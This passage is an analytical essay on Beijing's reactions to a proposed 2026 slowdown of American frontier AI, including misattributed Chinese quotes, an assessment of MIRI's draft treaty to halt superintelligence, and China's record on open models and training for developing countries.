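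The next day a reporter asked Guo again about the calls for a slowdown, and also how China assessed the risks of AI. He answered more calmly this time, saying it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, called the UN the main channel for governing AI, and mentioned the new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before.

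This second answer makes it more likely that the "threat narratives" in the first were mainly about China, because a government that thought the dangers of AI were invented would be unlikely to call for safeguards against losing control of it. The two answers may also differ because the questions did, as only the second reporter is known to have asked about China's view of the risks. Guo also had a diplomatic reason for restraint, because Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September and officials were planning AI talks before then.

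Guo did not mention hegemony in either answer, as reported, or say whether China opposed slowing down or was willing to do it. His remark about single countries and companies is an objection to who would set the terms, and it leaves open what Beijing would do if others set them.

### What the state press added

Newspapers made the accusations that the ministry left out. China Daily's editorial of 14 September called the executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. China Daily compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

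The image is partly fair. If companies in democracies agreed first on safety standards and limits, China would probably be asked to comply with rules it had not helped write. But Amodei had said that the steps could overlap and that worldwide pacing would need China's cooperation, so he was not proposing to exclude China permanently. The word "coordinated" is harder to defend. Altman and Musk endorsed an essay after it appeared, which is weak evidence of a joint plan.

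China Daily also claimed that Washington was turning to software because its curbs on chips had failed. That repeats the weakest part of the Chinese case against export controls, and Amodei wanted stricter chip controls as well as action on software. The editorial ended on a more conciliatory note, recommending that the two countries cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcoming their planned dialogue on AI safety.

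Global Times had replied a day earlier, in harsher terms. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the real aim was to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and shut China out of AI governance, as reported in Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Chinese officials normally make the charge of technological hegemony about chips, but the editorial made it about a safety proposal.

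In the same editorial, Global Times warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The newspaper accepted the fear behind Amodei's proposal and used it as a reason to include China. This is a better argument than the one about hegemony, because frontier developers in either country can cause an accident, and an agreement that covers only one country does not restrain developers in the other.

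On 14 September Global Times published a longer report with three Chinese experts, which the English site of People's Daily reprinted. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, called Amodei's position contradictory because he wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow its AI. Amodei could answer that a larger lead gives America more room to be careful and China more reason to negotiate. Xiang's point is still serious, because Amodei called the next three to five years the period when AI matters most geopolitically, and he was asking China to cooperate with a country that meant to pull further ahead during those years. The essay offered China little beyond some protection from a disaster.

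The other two experts questioned Amodei's motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with him, said an AI company becomes more valuable when people believe its technology will decide national security, because they then see it as "strategic infrastructure". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said cheap Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business. Global Times supported these arguments by citing criticism from the BBC and The Atlantic, and the Associated Press's observation that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

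Anthropic clearly has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition, but that does not show that its safety argument was a cover. Earlier in 2026 the company had published a paper calling for tighter controls on Chinese developers' access to computing power and for action against distillation, to give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028. It argued for those measures on their own merits, so it did not need a slowdown to justify them. The paper also supports the Chinese side's case, though, because it shows that Anthropic wanted to hold China back before Amodei called for slower progress at home.

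### Remarks that reporters misattributed

Some of the most quotable Chinese responses were not about the essay. On 9 September, three days before it appeared, the commerce ministry said it had seen "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* shows that the ministry was replying to an accusation made the day before by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency. The ministry's sentence begins "The relevant US statement", which fits an announcement by three federal agencies much better than an executive's blog post. Stan, writing for the technology site The Next Web, nevertheless reported the remark as a response to the essay.

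Stan cited a Global Times report of 14 September, which may have repeated the ministry's earlier statement as background. The mistake makes Beijing look less discerning than it was. The Next Web's introduction to the article criticized the ministry for treating a personal blog post as White House policy, but the quoted words are not evidence that it did.

In its statement of 9 September, the ministry applied the charge of hegemony to American action against distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Amodei asked for such action three days later, so the ministry would very likely have objected to that part of his essay in the same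 terms.

It is less certain that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, was responding to the call for a slowdown. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported, citing the Washington Post, that Chen had directly linked the slowdown initiative to American export controls. His article appeared on a magazine's WeChat account on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. But it was in that magazine's eighth issue of 2026, according to the Hong Kong financial news report *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (etnet, 2026). If the magazine is monthly, Chen probably finished his article before Amodei's was published.

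The content also suggests that Chen was not responding to the calls for a slowdown. He listed six risks from AI: to political security, network security, state secrets, balanced technological development, social governance and the conduct of war. The passage that The Insider quotes comes from the fourth, where he made the standard complaint about export controls, criticizing unnamed countries for using "national security" to justify blacklists, technology controls and closed-source systems. Neither etnet's report nor the fuller summary in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* mentions Amodei or a slowdown. Anthropic comes up only because Chen named its Mythos model as an example of AI that makes cyberattacks easier.

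Someone may have released the article online that weekend because of the American debate, and the timing encouraged reporters to connect the two. Without better evidence, Chen's article should count as a Chinese minister's view of AI risk, not as an answer to Amodei. It shows that the head of China's main intelligence agency considers both American controls and American models dangerous.

A third error appeared in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, which said that Xi had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Reuters attributes the phrase to the Global Times editorial. Readers of these versions would have believed that China's president and two of its ministries or ministers had denounced the slowdown in the language of the Cold War and hegemony. The government's actual comments to the press about it were Guo's two fairly short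 answers.

### Trump said no as well

Trump rejected the slowdown before the Chinese foreign ministry had commented. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* reports that he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September (the 14th, according to Reuters) that "very negative forces" were stirring up fears of things that would not happen, and that whoever won in AI would win overall. Mint reports that the next day he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax". He added that critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want American AI to succeed, possibly including China.

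Mint saw similarities between Trump's reaction and Beijing's. Both governments criticized the executives and talked about exaggerated fears. But Trump denied that the danger existed, while Guo, on the second day, asked for stronger protection against it. Trump also thought a slowdown could let China overtake the United States, whereas the Chinese press thought its purpose was to prevent that. Each had a different part of Amodei's proposal in mind. If American companies simply slowed down, China would probably gain ground, but the proposal included measures against China to prevent this.

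In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report of 16 September (Qi, 2026), several Chinese commentators argued that both sides of the American disagreement wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that officials wanted to keep American technological hegemony, while the companies hoped to stop competitors from catching up. He doubted that any company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

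There is some truth in this. In that week's American debate, people who agreed on little else treated China as a competitor to beat. *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, also concluded that Trump and Amodei agreed on the need to stop China from catching up. Amodei wanted democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", almost exactly what Jake Sullivan had said about chips in 2022. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because it would make America lose its advantage over China.

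Trump and Amodei disagreed on policy, however. Trump was willing to sell China the H200, while Amodei opposed selling it any powerful AI chips. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators and limits on the pace of American companies, but Trump's remarks gave him little reason to expect either. Another weakness of the Global Times argument is that no American policy could be evidence against it if both racing ahead and slowing down count as containment.

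Ma's prediction is easier to test. He would be at least partly wrong if a company delayed its own models while Chinese competitors continued. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that such a delay could still suit Washington. If American companies held back finished models for six months, Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from, and the American lead might hold or grow. A Chinese official who knew this would have reason to distrust even a sincere American slowdown.

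### A slowdown tied to containment

Amodei proposed slowing American AI development while taking measures to slow China's more. He also heads a company that competes with Chinese developers, and his proposal sorted countries by political system. Any of these factors could have provoked a hostile reaction, so the Chinese response is poor evidence of how Beijing would treat a slowdown proposal without them.

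Critics mostly objected to containment, exclusion and American control over the rules. Few argued that faster AI would be safer or that the risks were imaginary. OhmyNews concluded that Beijing objected less to limiting the pace of AI development than to American companies setting the limit. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lianhe Zaobao that the disagreement was about who defines safety rules and how safety relates to development. He accepted that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but worried that they would become competition policy if Washington judged them by how much they delayed China.

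Analysts outside the Chinese system drew similar distinctions. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on interviews in the Guardian, quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner as saying that Amodei and the Chinese government have "more common ground than people might assume". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia was more pessimistic, saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He said Beijing saw AI as a core part of its sovereignty, which it would not risk after years of catching up.

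Su's second point would apply even to a fair proposal, because a country that is catching up has less to gain from slowing down than the leader does. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, and that the government presents AI as a source of growth and national power. The complaint about containment may have been both sincere and convenient, since it let Beijing reject the proposal without discussing its own pace. Guo could have said that China would consider slowing down if the United States dropped the controls, but by all accounts of his answers he did not.

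An official Chinese reaction to the July 2026 employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" might have given a cleaner comparison. A reaction from that summer would predate Amodei's essay, which linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the letter's site and requested measures against China. Guo's September answers are no substitute, because reporters asked him about Amodei, Altman and Musk, and the published accounts of his replies do not mention the letter.

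Despite the essay, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking to Washington through the new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Amodei (2026) kept the same terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments had agreed on, but still wanted coordination with China to go together with "holding the line on export controls". He again called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

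By then Washington had partly acted on his request to close off remote access to computing power, which a November rule restricted. BIS had wanted authority over this for some time, so the essay may have had little influence on the rule. The limits on American companies still consisted of an outline for possible legislation and some voluntary steps by Anthropic. A Chinese official who had said in September that the US would contain China without slowing its own AI development could have cited both facts two months later.

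## How would the argument be used against a Western-led halt?

Most of the Chinese argument would hold up against a halt that Western states wrote among themselves and enforced by withholding chips, but it would be much weaker against one that set the same limits for everyone. No Chinese official is known to have made the full argument against a halt, so the version below is reconstructed from the Initiative, the Action Plan, official statements about chip controls, and the reactions to the proposed slowdown in September 2026.

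1. Every state has an equal right to develop AI.
2. A halt removes that right.
3. The states that draft the halt already have the strongest models and most of the chips.
4. They ask everyone else to accept finished rules.
5. They punish any state that refuses by cutting off its supply of chips.
6. The halt is therefore a technology cartel, an agreement among the leaders to protect their lead.

The five premises don't establish the conclusion, because they describe only what a halt would do. The charge of a cartel is also about motive, and leaders who were simply afraid of their next models might write the same treaty. The fact that the leaders would restrict themselves too is not much of a defence, because members of an oil cartel also limit their own production to raise the price. A better test is whether the drafters would profit from the limits, for instance by selling access to models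 that nobody else was allowed to match.

### Can an equal right go with an equal ban?

Few governments would deny that states have an equal right to develop AI. The usual reply to the argument is that a right to develop a technology doesn't include a right to endanger everyone else with it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but ties it to a promise not to build weapons.

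Beijing could answer that everyone knows what a nuclear bomb does, whereas nobody has shown at what point AI becomes dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that supports a halt, concedes part of this. It says that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and it proposes a low limit for that reason. But the uncertainty applies to all developers, including American ones, so it doesn't justify exempting countries that are behind. The premise can still be defended as an equal right to develop AI that people can keep under control, which is roughly what the Initiative asks for if its proposals on equal rights and human control are read together.

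Equality alone doesn't determine how much AI a country may build. States have equal rights whether all of them may train models of any size or none may train a model above a certain size. Only a rule that allows some states to do what it forbids to others breaks the principle. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chemical weapons for all its members, which have kept their chemical industries. The United States and Russia had to destroy enormous stocks under it.

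A halt therefore violates the Chinese principle only if the right to develop AI also guarantees some minimum, such as enough AI for a poor country to grow richer. Supporters would reply that a halt still allows almost everything useful, because most countries have no plans to build frontier models. That depends on the limit, which is quite low in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what a frontier model takes. They estimate that sixteen H100 chips would need two years to do that many, so a thousand would need about twelve days. At 2025 prices, a thousand would cost around $31 million. Developers in Brazil or Indonesia could afford that, so the ban would stop some of them as well as the leading American ones.

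The halt might also last for decades, and Beijing could fairly say that an equal ban of that length would affect countries differently depending on their stage of development. That is a reason to argue about the limit and the exceptions, but it doesn't make an equal ban discriminatory. The charge of a cartel has to rest on what the leaders already own, who writes the rules and how they enforce them.

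### Existing models, authorship and enforcement

The United States has the strongest models and most of the chips, so supporters of a halt could reply that the leader also gives up the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the costs of their plan. This reply is only partly convincing, because their draft would stop the lead from growing but would not make anyone delete existing models. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. The owners could keep running these models and selling access, while a newcomer could not lawfully train one of the same size.

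Open-weight models reduce the problem. Some models above the limit, including DeepSeek's R1, are free to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using them. A halt would preserve the advantage of the best closed models over the best open ones. A treaty could narrow that advantage by retiring the strongest closed models or by guaranteeing every member access on the same terms. The guarantee would need some protection against the model owner's government, because the US government showed in June 2026 that it could immediately bar foreigners from using an American model.

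Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below what the leading states already have. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, but the treaty also fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A halt that froze the existing order in AI could lead to similar resentment and withdrawal, even if it required real sacrifices from the leading states.

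The complaint about finished rules is strongest when applied to future amendments. The existing text is easier to defend, because states often join treaties they did not help write, and a small group can agree on a text much faster than 190 governments. But in MIRI's draft, an amendment takes effect once the members of an Executive Council agree on it. Other members may make recommendations, which the council can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. A state that joined would be accepting both the present text and whatever the council decided afterwards.

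Of the argument's premises, chip denial matters most in practice. Its supporters reason that one reckless project anywhere could defeat the purpose of a halt. MIRI argues in a separate post that the most cautious countries would otherwise slow down while the least cautious raced ahead. An unmonitored stock of chips is also a danger in itself, because inspectors cannot check it. These concerns justify refusing chips to a country that rejects inspectors, but they are a poor reason to refuse them to a country that accepts inspectors and objects to the treaty on other grounds, such as having no vote on amendments. If both countries are denied chips, Beijing can cite this as its best evidence that the aim is obedience.

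Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat works only if the target also believes it will be spared if it complies. A government considering a halt would therefore want to know that joining would get it chips and keep them coming. Washington's record here is bad. It stopped sales of the H20 chip to China and allowed them again within months, and in November 2026 it imposed new licence requirements on Singapore, a founding member of the US-led Pax Silica.

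China has even less to fear from the threat, because it already cannot buy the newest American chips. A coalition that wanted Beijing to join would probably have more success offering to relax the controls, but it would have to convince Beijing that Washington would not reimpose them later.

### A published proposal, provision by provision

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents its fifteen-article draft treaty as one example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and many of the treaty's numbers are guesses. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If American allies took China's seat, the same text would create a Western-led halt, and the Chinese objections to each provision would be much stronger.

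The draft would let developers train models without permission below 10^22 operations and ban training runs above 10^24. For runs in between, American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. A university in São Paulo would need the consent of two foreign governments to train a medium-sized model. The United States and China would also need each other's consent, but no other country would have a say over their training runs.

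The draft would give members 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities, and members would update the inventory at least every 90 days. Sales of AI chips to members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial, the term BIS uses for its own licences. Non-members would also need special authorization to buy ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. The 28-nanometre technology dates from around 2011, and manufacturers use such chips in cars and household electronics. The "small yard, high fence" complaint therefore applies more strongly to this clause than to American controls.

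Under the draft agreement, inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously and might install devices that let the council switch chips off remotely. If someone reported a secret site, the council could order an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory, while Brazil or France could not. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might suffer if countries saw such differences as unfair.

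The draft would let existing models stay in use, and it encourages AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could let some of these systems exceed the training limit. The draft's restrictions on research are harder for China to accept, because they cover better ways of manufacturing AI chips as well as more efficient designs. Some of that research might continue under supervision, but the general aim is to stop progress in chips. China is still trying to catch up with the leading chipmakers, and this clause might prevent it from ever doing so.

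The draft starts with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, it allows sabotage and military strikes against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. MIRI's post adds import bans on AI services from non-member countries. It also proposes rewards for joining, including access to the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

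For each provision, the table quotes one sentence from the Initiative or the Action Plan against it and one in its favour. The quotations come from the official English texts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Provision | What Beijing could quote against it | What supporters could quote back |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | All countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI" (Initiative) | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Initiative) |
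| Chip tracking and denial | "We also oppose creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain" (Initiative) | AI technologies should be ones "that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced" (Initiative) |
| Inspections | "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries" (Initiative) | "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" (Action Plan) |
| Permitted AI and banned research | "we encourage efforts of bold experimentation and exploration" (Action Plan) | "explore categorized and tiered management approaches" (Action Plan) |
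| Penalties for non-members | Opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" (Initiative) | "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" (Initiative) |
| Amendments by the council | "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making" (Initiative) | Supports UN talks on "an international institution to govern AI" (Initiative) |

Supporters of a halt have their strongest case on the training limit. If nobody can show that a more powerful system would remain under human control, a developer who follows the Initiative should arguably not build it yet. Beijing could reply that the Initiative asks developers to make AI controllable, and that testing and gradual improvement are how to do it. Both readings are reasonable, since the Initiative does not define control.

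The supporters' quotation on chips is much weaker evidence than it appears. The Initiative calls for people to be able to monitor and trace AI technologies, which falls well short of counting the processors in a foreign data centre. A Chinese diplomat could also cite sovereignty to keep inspectors out without contradicting the Action Plan's support for risk testing.

On penalties, Beijing clearly has the stronger argument from the texts. "Equal rules" could support punishing everyone who breaks a rule, but only after everyone has accepted it, and neither document supports punishing a state for staying out. Supporters of that provision would have to defend it as a response to a danger that crosses borders, without relying on the Chinese texts.

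### Three ways to design a halt

A Western coalition is the easiest design to imagine politically, because Washington already controls most of the supply of AI chips and has allies used to coordinating with it. The second design is an open coalition, in which any state may help write the text and all face the same limits. An early draft along these lines, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The NPT treats five recognized nuclear powers differently from everyone else, while the chemical convention imposes the same prohibition on all its members. A halt modeled on the NPT would invite the charge of being a cartel, which one modeled on the chemical convention would mostly avoid.

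The third design starts with an agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's draft includes a possible six-stage path. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come only in the third stage. Other countries could join voluntary disclosures before then, but Washington and Beijing would lead the negotiations.

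| Premise | Western coalition that denies chips | Open coalition with equal limits | US–China agreement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal right to develop AI | Survives, and the coalition violates it if outsiders lose chips for permitted uses | Survives, and an equal ban respects it | Survives, but two states have powers the others lack |
| A halt removes the right | True for outsiders in practice | True only above the limit | True above the limit; below it, medium-sized runs need two governments' consent |
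| Drafters have the best models and most chips | True | Partly true, unless the treaty shares or retires closed models | True, and China is one of the drafters |
| Others must accept finished rules | True | False for states that negotiate | True for almost everyone else |
| Refusal means losing chips | True | True only for states that reject monitoring, if the drafters are careful | True, and with China enforcing the rule |
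| Who is likely to complain | China, Russia, many developing countries | States that want no limit at all | India, Brazil, European governments |

A Western-led halt would give Beijing almost everything it needs to make this argument, and it might not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A coalition of American allies would do little better unless denying China chips slowed it considerably, because China, the country most likely to catch up, would still be outside the coalition. The coalition would then have to choose between giving up its halt and escalating against a nuclear power.

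An open coalition answers most of the charge but is slow to build. Deciding everything by consensus, as the Initiative recommends, would let any one government block a decision, but neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to accept the results of majority votes. Enforcement would also still depend on American export law. Letting any country that accepts inspections buy chips, with an international body rather than BIS issuing the licences, would reduce that dependence, though Congress might not agree to it.

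If the United States and China reached an agreement first, Beijing would have trouble calling it a cartel, since China would be a founding member. But other governments could make the same argument almost unchanged. Indian diplomats could quote the Initiative's sentence on equal rights and ask why China now approves or refuses India's training runs. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states, "even if some are reluctant". That may be realistic, but critics could say that reluctant states joining under pressure from two very large members is how a cartel works.

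Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a slightly wider start. The first negotiators would be the United States, China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips, and an international agency would set the limit in discussion with the signatories. This would bring in places such as South Korea and Taiwan, though Taiwan's status would be a difficulty for Beijing. But the signatories would still restrict exports of high-end hardware to everyone who stayed out, and the founders would be the states that already have that hardware. The published plans that look most enforceable tend to be the most vulnerable to the Chinese complaint.

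### Where Beijing would make its case

The United Nations is the most obvious place for China to use the argument, and it has a close precedent there. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which complained of undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. This suggests that a Western-led halt would prompt a similar resolution on AI, which would have a good chance of passing but would not be binding. The Security Council is more important. MIRI's draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps before force, but China could veto any sanctions there, and presumably would if they were meant to enforce a Western-led halt.

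WAICO could issue a statement against a halt, though this is mostly inference. Iran condemned unilateral coercive measures at the organization's first meeting, but its speech did not represent a joint position. Kazakhstan, which also belongs to Pax Silica, would have reason to resist a statement that was too hostile.

China would probably win more support by offering AI models than by making statements. Its open-weight models are already popular, and Xi has promised training places for developing countries. If China stayed outside a Western halt, it might soon be the only country still releasing better models, and every government would have to consider what it would give up by joining the West. Members would give up even more under MIRI's proposed import ban, because they would have to stop using AI services from China. China is less likely to offer computing power for now, because its own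 developers are short of chips.

China could also file a trade complaint, as it did over American chip controls in December 2022. A complaint about a halt would face the same security exception and the same lack of a working appeals body, so it would be useful mainly as publicity. World trade rules also allow restrictions that a government imposes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter for peace and security. A halt backed by the Security Council would be very hard to challenge, but China could veto that backing.

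Countermeasures have the strongest precedent. ESCAP, the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, records that China answered American tariffs in 2025 with tariffs, export controls on critical minerals and restrictions on American companies. It suspended or reduced some of these measures after talks in May of that year. China would probably respond similarly to a halt that came with new chip restrictions, though this is an inference. A shortage of minerals would slow the production of AI chips, which supporters of a halt might welcome, but it would also hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers in the countries behind the halt, and their complaints could break up the coalition.

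### When words bind the accused, and when they bind the accuser

*Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, by Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, argues that rhetoric can force an opponent to give way, though many scholars of international relations would dismiss the Chinese statements as talk. In what Krebs and Jackson call rhetorical coercion, one side leaves the other without a reply that the audience will accept, and the losing side gives way without changing its private beliefs. They doubt explanations that rely on persuasion, partly because outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone has changed their mind.

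In their model, an argument has a frame, which defines the issue, and an implication, which is what should follow from it. The opponent can contest either. Suppose Beijing tells undecided governments that a halt is about fairness to developing countries, and that fairness rules out cutting off their chips. Washington would struggle to reject the frame, because in 2024 it co-sponsored the Chinese resolution that called for a non-discriminatory environment for AI. It could still contest the implication by saying that any country may have chips if it accepts the same monitoring as everyone else. That reply works only if the treaty includes that rule. Washington would have no good answer if chips went to allies but not to equally well-monitored outsiders.

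The charge is therefore most likely to constrain the drafters when they have endorsed equal treatment themselves, their text visibly departs from it, and they need the support of governments that care about it. A halt that depended on Brazil, India and Indonesia would meet all three conditions if it copied the penalties in MIRI's draft. A small group of American allies would care less about the charge, because most of those offended would not be part of the negotiations.

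The same mechanism can trap the accuser. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used the term "rhetorical entrapment" in his work on the European Union's eastern expansion. Western European governments had promised for decades that the community was open to all European democracies. When the former communist states applied, some members feared losing money and influence, but they could not openly refuse without going back on that promise.

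Beijing has made promises of this kind about AI, telling other governments that it supports human control and equal rules, and it sent the Initiative to a UN commission again in 2025. Supporters of a halt could try to hold it to these statements, but general appeals to human control would fail, because Beijing could agree with them and keep developing AI. Supporters would need to make a precise offer, such as one training limit for all countries, the same inspectors in the United States and China, access to chips for every country that admits the inspectors, and a role for China in the drafting from the start. Beijing could then no longer complain of exclusion, and would have to accept, find a new objection or admit that it wanted to catch up first.

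Beijing could still raise respectable objections. It could ask what happens to the closed American models that already exceed the limit, and if the coalition had no answer, Beijing would have a credible reason to refuse. It could also cite the Initiative's call for a gradual approach to ask for years of preparation.

The comparison with the European Union has limits too. Its reluctant members stood to lose subsidies and votes, while a halt affects what both governments regard as national survival, and a state may accept much embarrassment to protect that. Western leaders also have to answer critics in their parliaments and newspapers, whereas the Chinese government can keep an awkward comparison out of its domestic press. Pressure on Beijing to honour its words would therefore have to come from abroad, mainly from developing countries whose support it wants. Those governments would need to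 care enough about the offer to ask why Beijing was refusing it. Most of them have so far asked both powers for chips, money and training, which a halt would not provide unless its drafters included them.

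## Does China practise the openness it asks of others?

Chinese companies publish some of the most capable AI models that anyone can download, and the Chinese government has let them. In 2026, though, the government began to control who may take Chinese AI technology abroad, and it has used minerals against the United States much as it accuses Washington of using chips. China's record on openness is good for models, modest for training offered to developing countries, and poor for supply chains and foreign ownership.

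### Who opened the models

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted particular interest in Silicon Valley, and some American companies have chosen Chinese models to save money, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that hackers had also used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* reports. A pro-Beijing commentary on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info puts total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion but cites no source, and one company's servers may download the same model many times.

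These models are less open than the Initiative's phrase "open-source terms" suggests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that most leading Chinese developers publish the trained parameters but not the training data or training code. A foreign engineer can run and adapt such a model but could not rebuild it from scratch. That is still far more access than OpenAI or Anthropic gives to its best models.

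The companies had commercial reasons to give their models away. Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (March 2025) that outside developers improve a free model at little cost to its maker, and that good free models make it harder for American companies to charge for theirs. Yoon also thought the companies might later restrict access to protect their revenue, and that Beijing might reconsider too.

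Alibaba had begun to restrict access by September 2025, when it kept the parameters of its largest model private, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. It did the same with Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and promised to publish only smaller versions. The government had by then proposed controls on models of that size, but Alibaba was selling its best model and giving away lesser ones long before anyone reported such plans. Its release decisions are therefore weak evidence of either an official clampdown or official generosity.

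Beijing can fairly take credit for letting companies publish their models, since it could have stopped them but did not. Xi also encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. That same summer, however, his officials were discussing whether to start blocking such releases.

### Training places, promised and delivered

In July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) adds that China will set up AI application centres with the African Union, the League of Arab States and other regional groupings. Xi also promised to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. The action plan that Chinese ministries issued the same day calls for more inclusive computing services and wider sharing of open-source AI, according to Global Times'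 *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026).

China seems to have provided few training places so far. In April 2026, 21 people from 12 developing countries attended a two-week course in Shanghai, according to CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University. At that size, a thousand places a year would take nearly fifty courses. Larger events would meet the target faster, and China holds some. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* reports that representatives of 37 countries attended a workshop at Peking University in September. A week of discussions and site visits may help an official writing AI rules, but it will not give a country its own AI industry.

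In late October China published a progress report on its 2024 capacity-building plan. China's Foreign Ministry said the report covered two years of results, practical experience and "vivid cases". In the published accounts of his remarks, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave no totals and did not say whether China had held all ten workshops that the plan promised by the end of 2025. Even with those details, a donor's report on its own aid would be weak evidence. The governments that sent trainees could provide better evidence by reporting what the trainees did afterwards.

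Guo also said all countries should obtain the underlying capacity to develop AI independently. Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta* (2026), a Serbian report, translates this as a right. No training course could provide that capacity, because a country would need chips, electricity and engineers, as well as the knowledge of how to build chips and data centres. Ten days before Guo's remarks, China's commerce ministry had proposed export licences for some of that knowledge, including certain AI chip designs and the technology for linking chips into large clusters.

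### What became of the July talks

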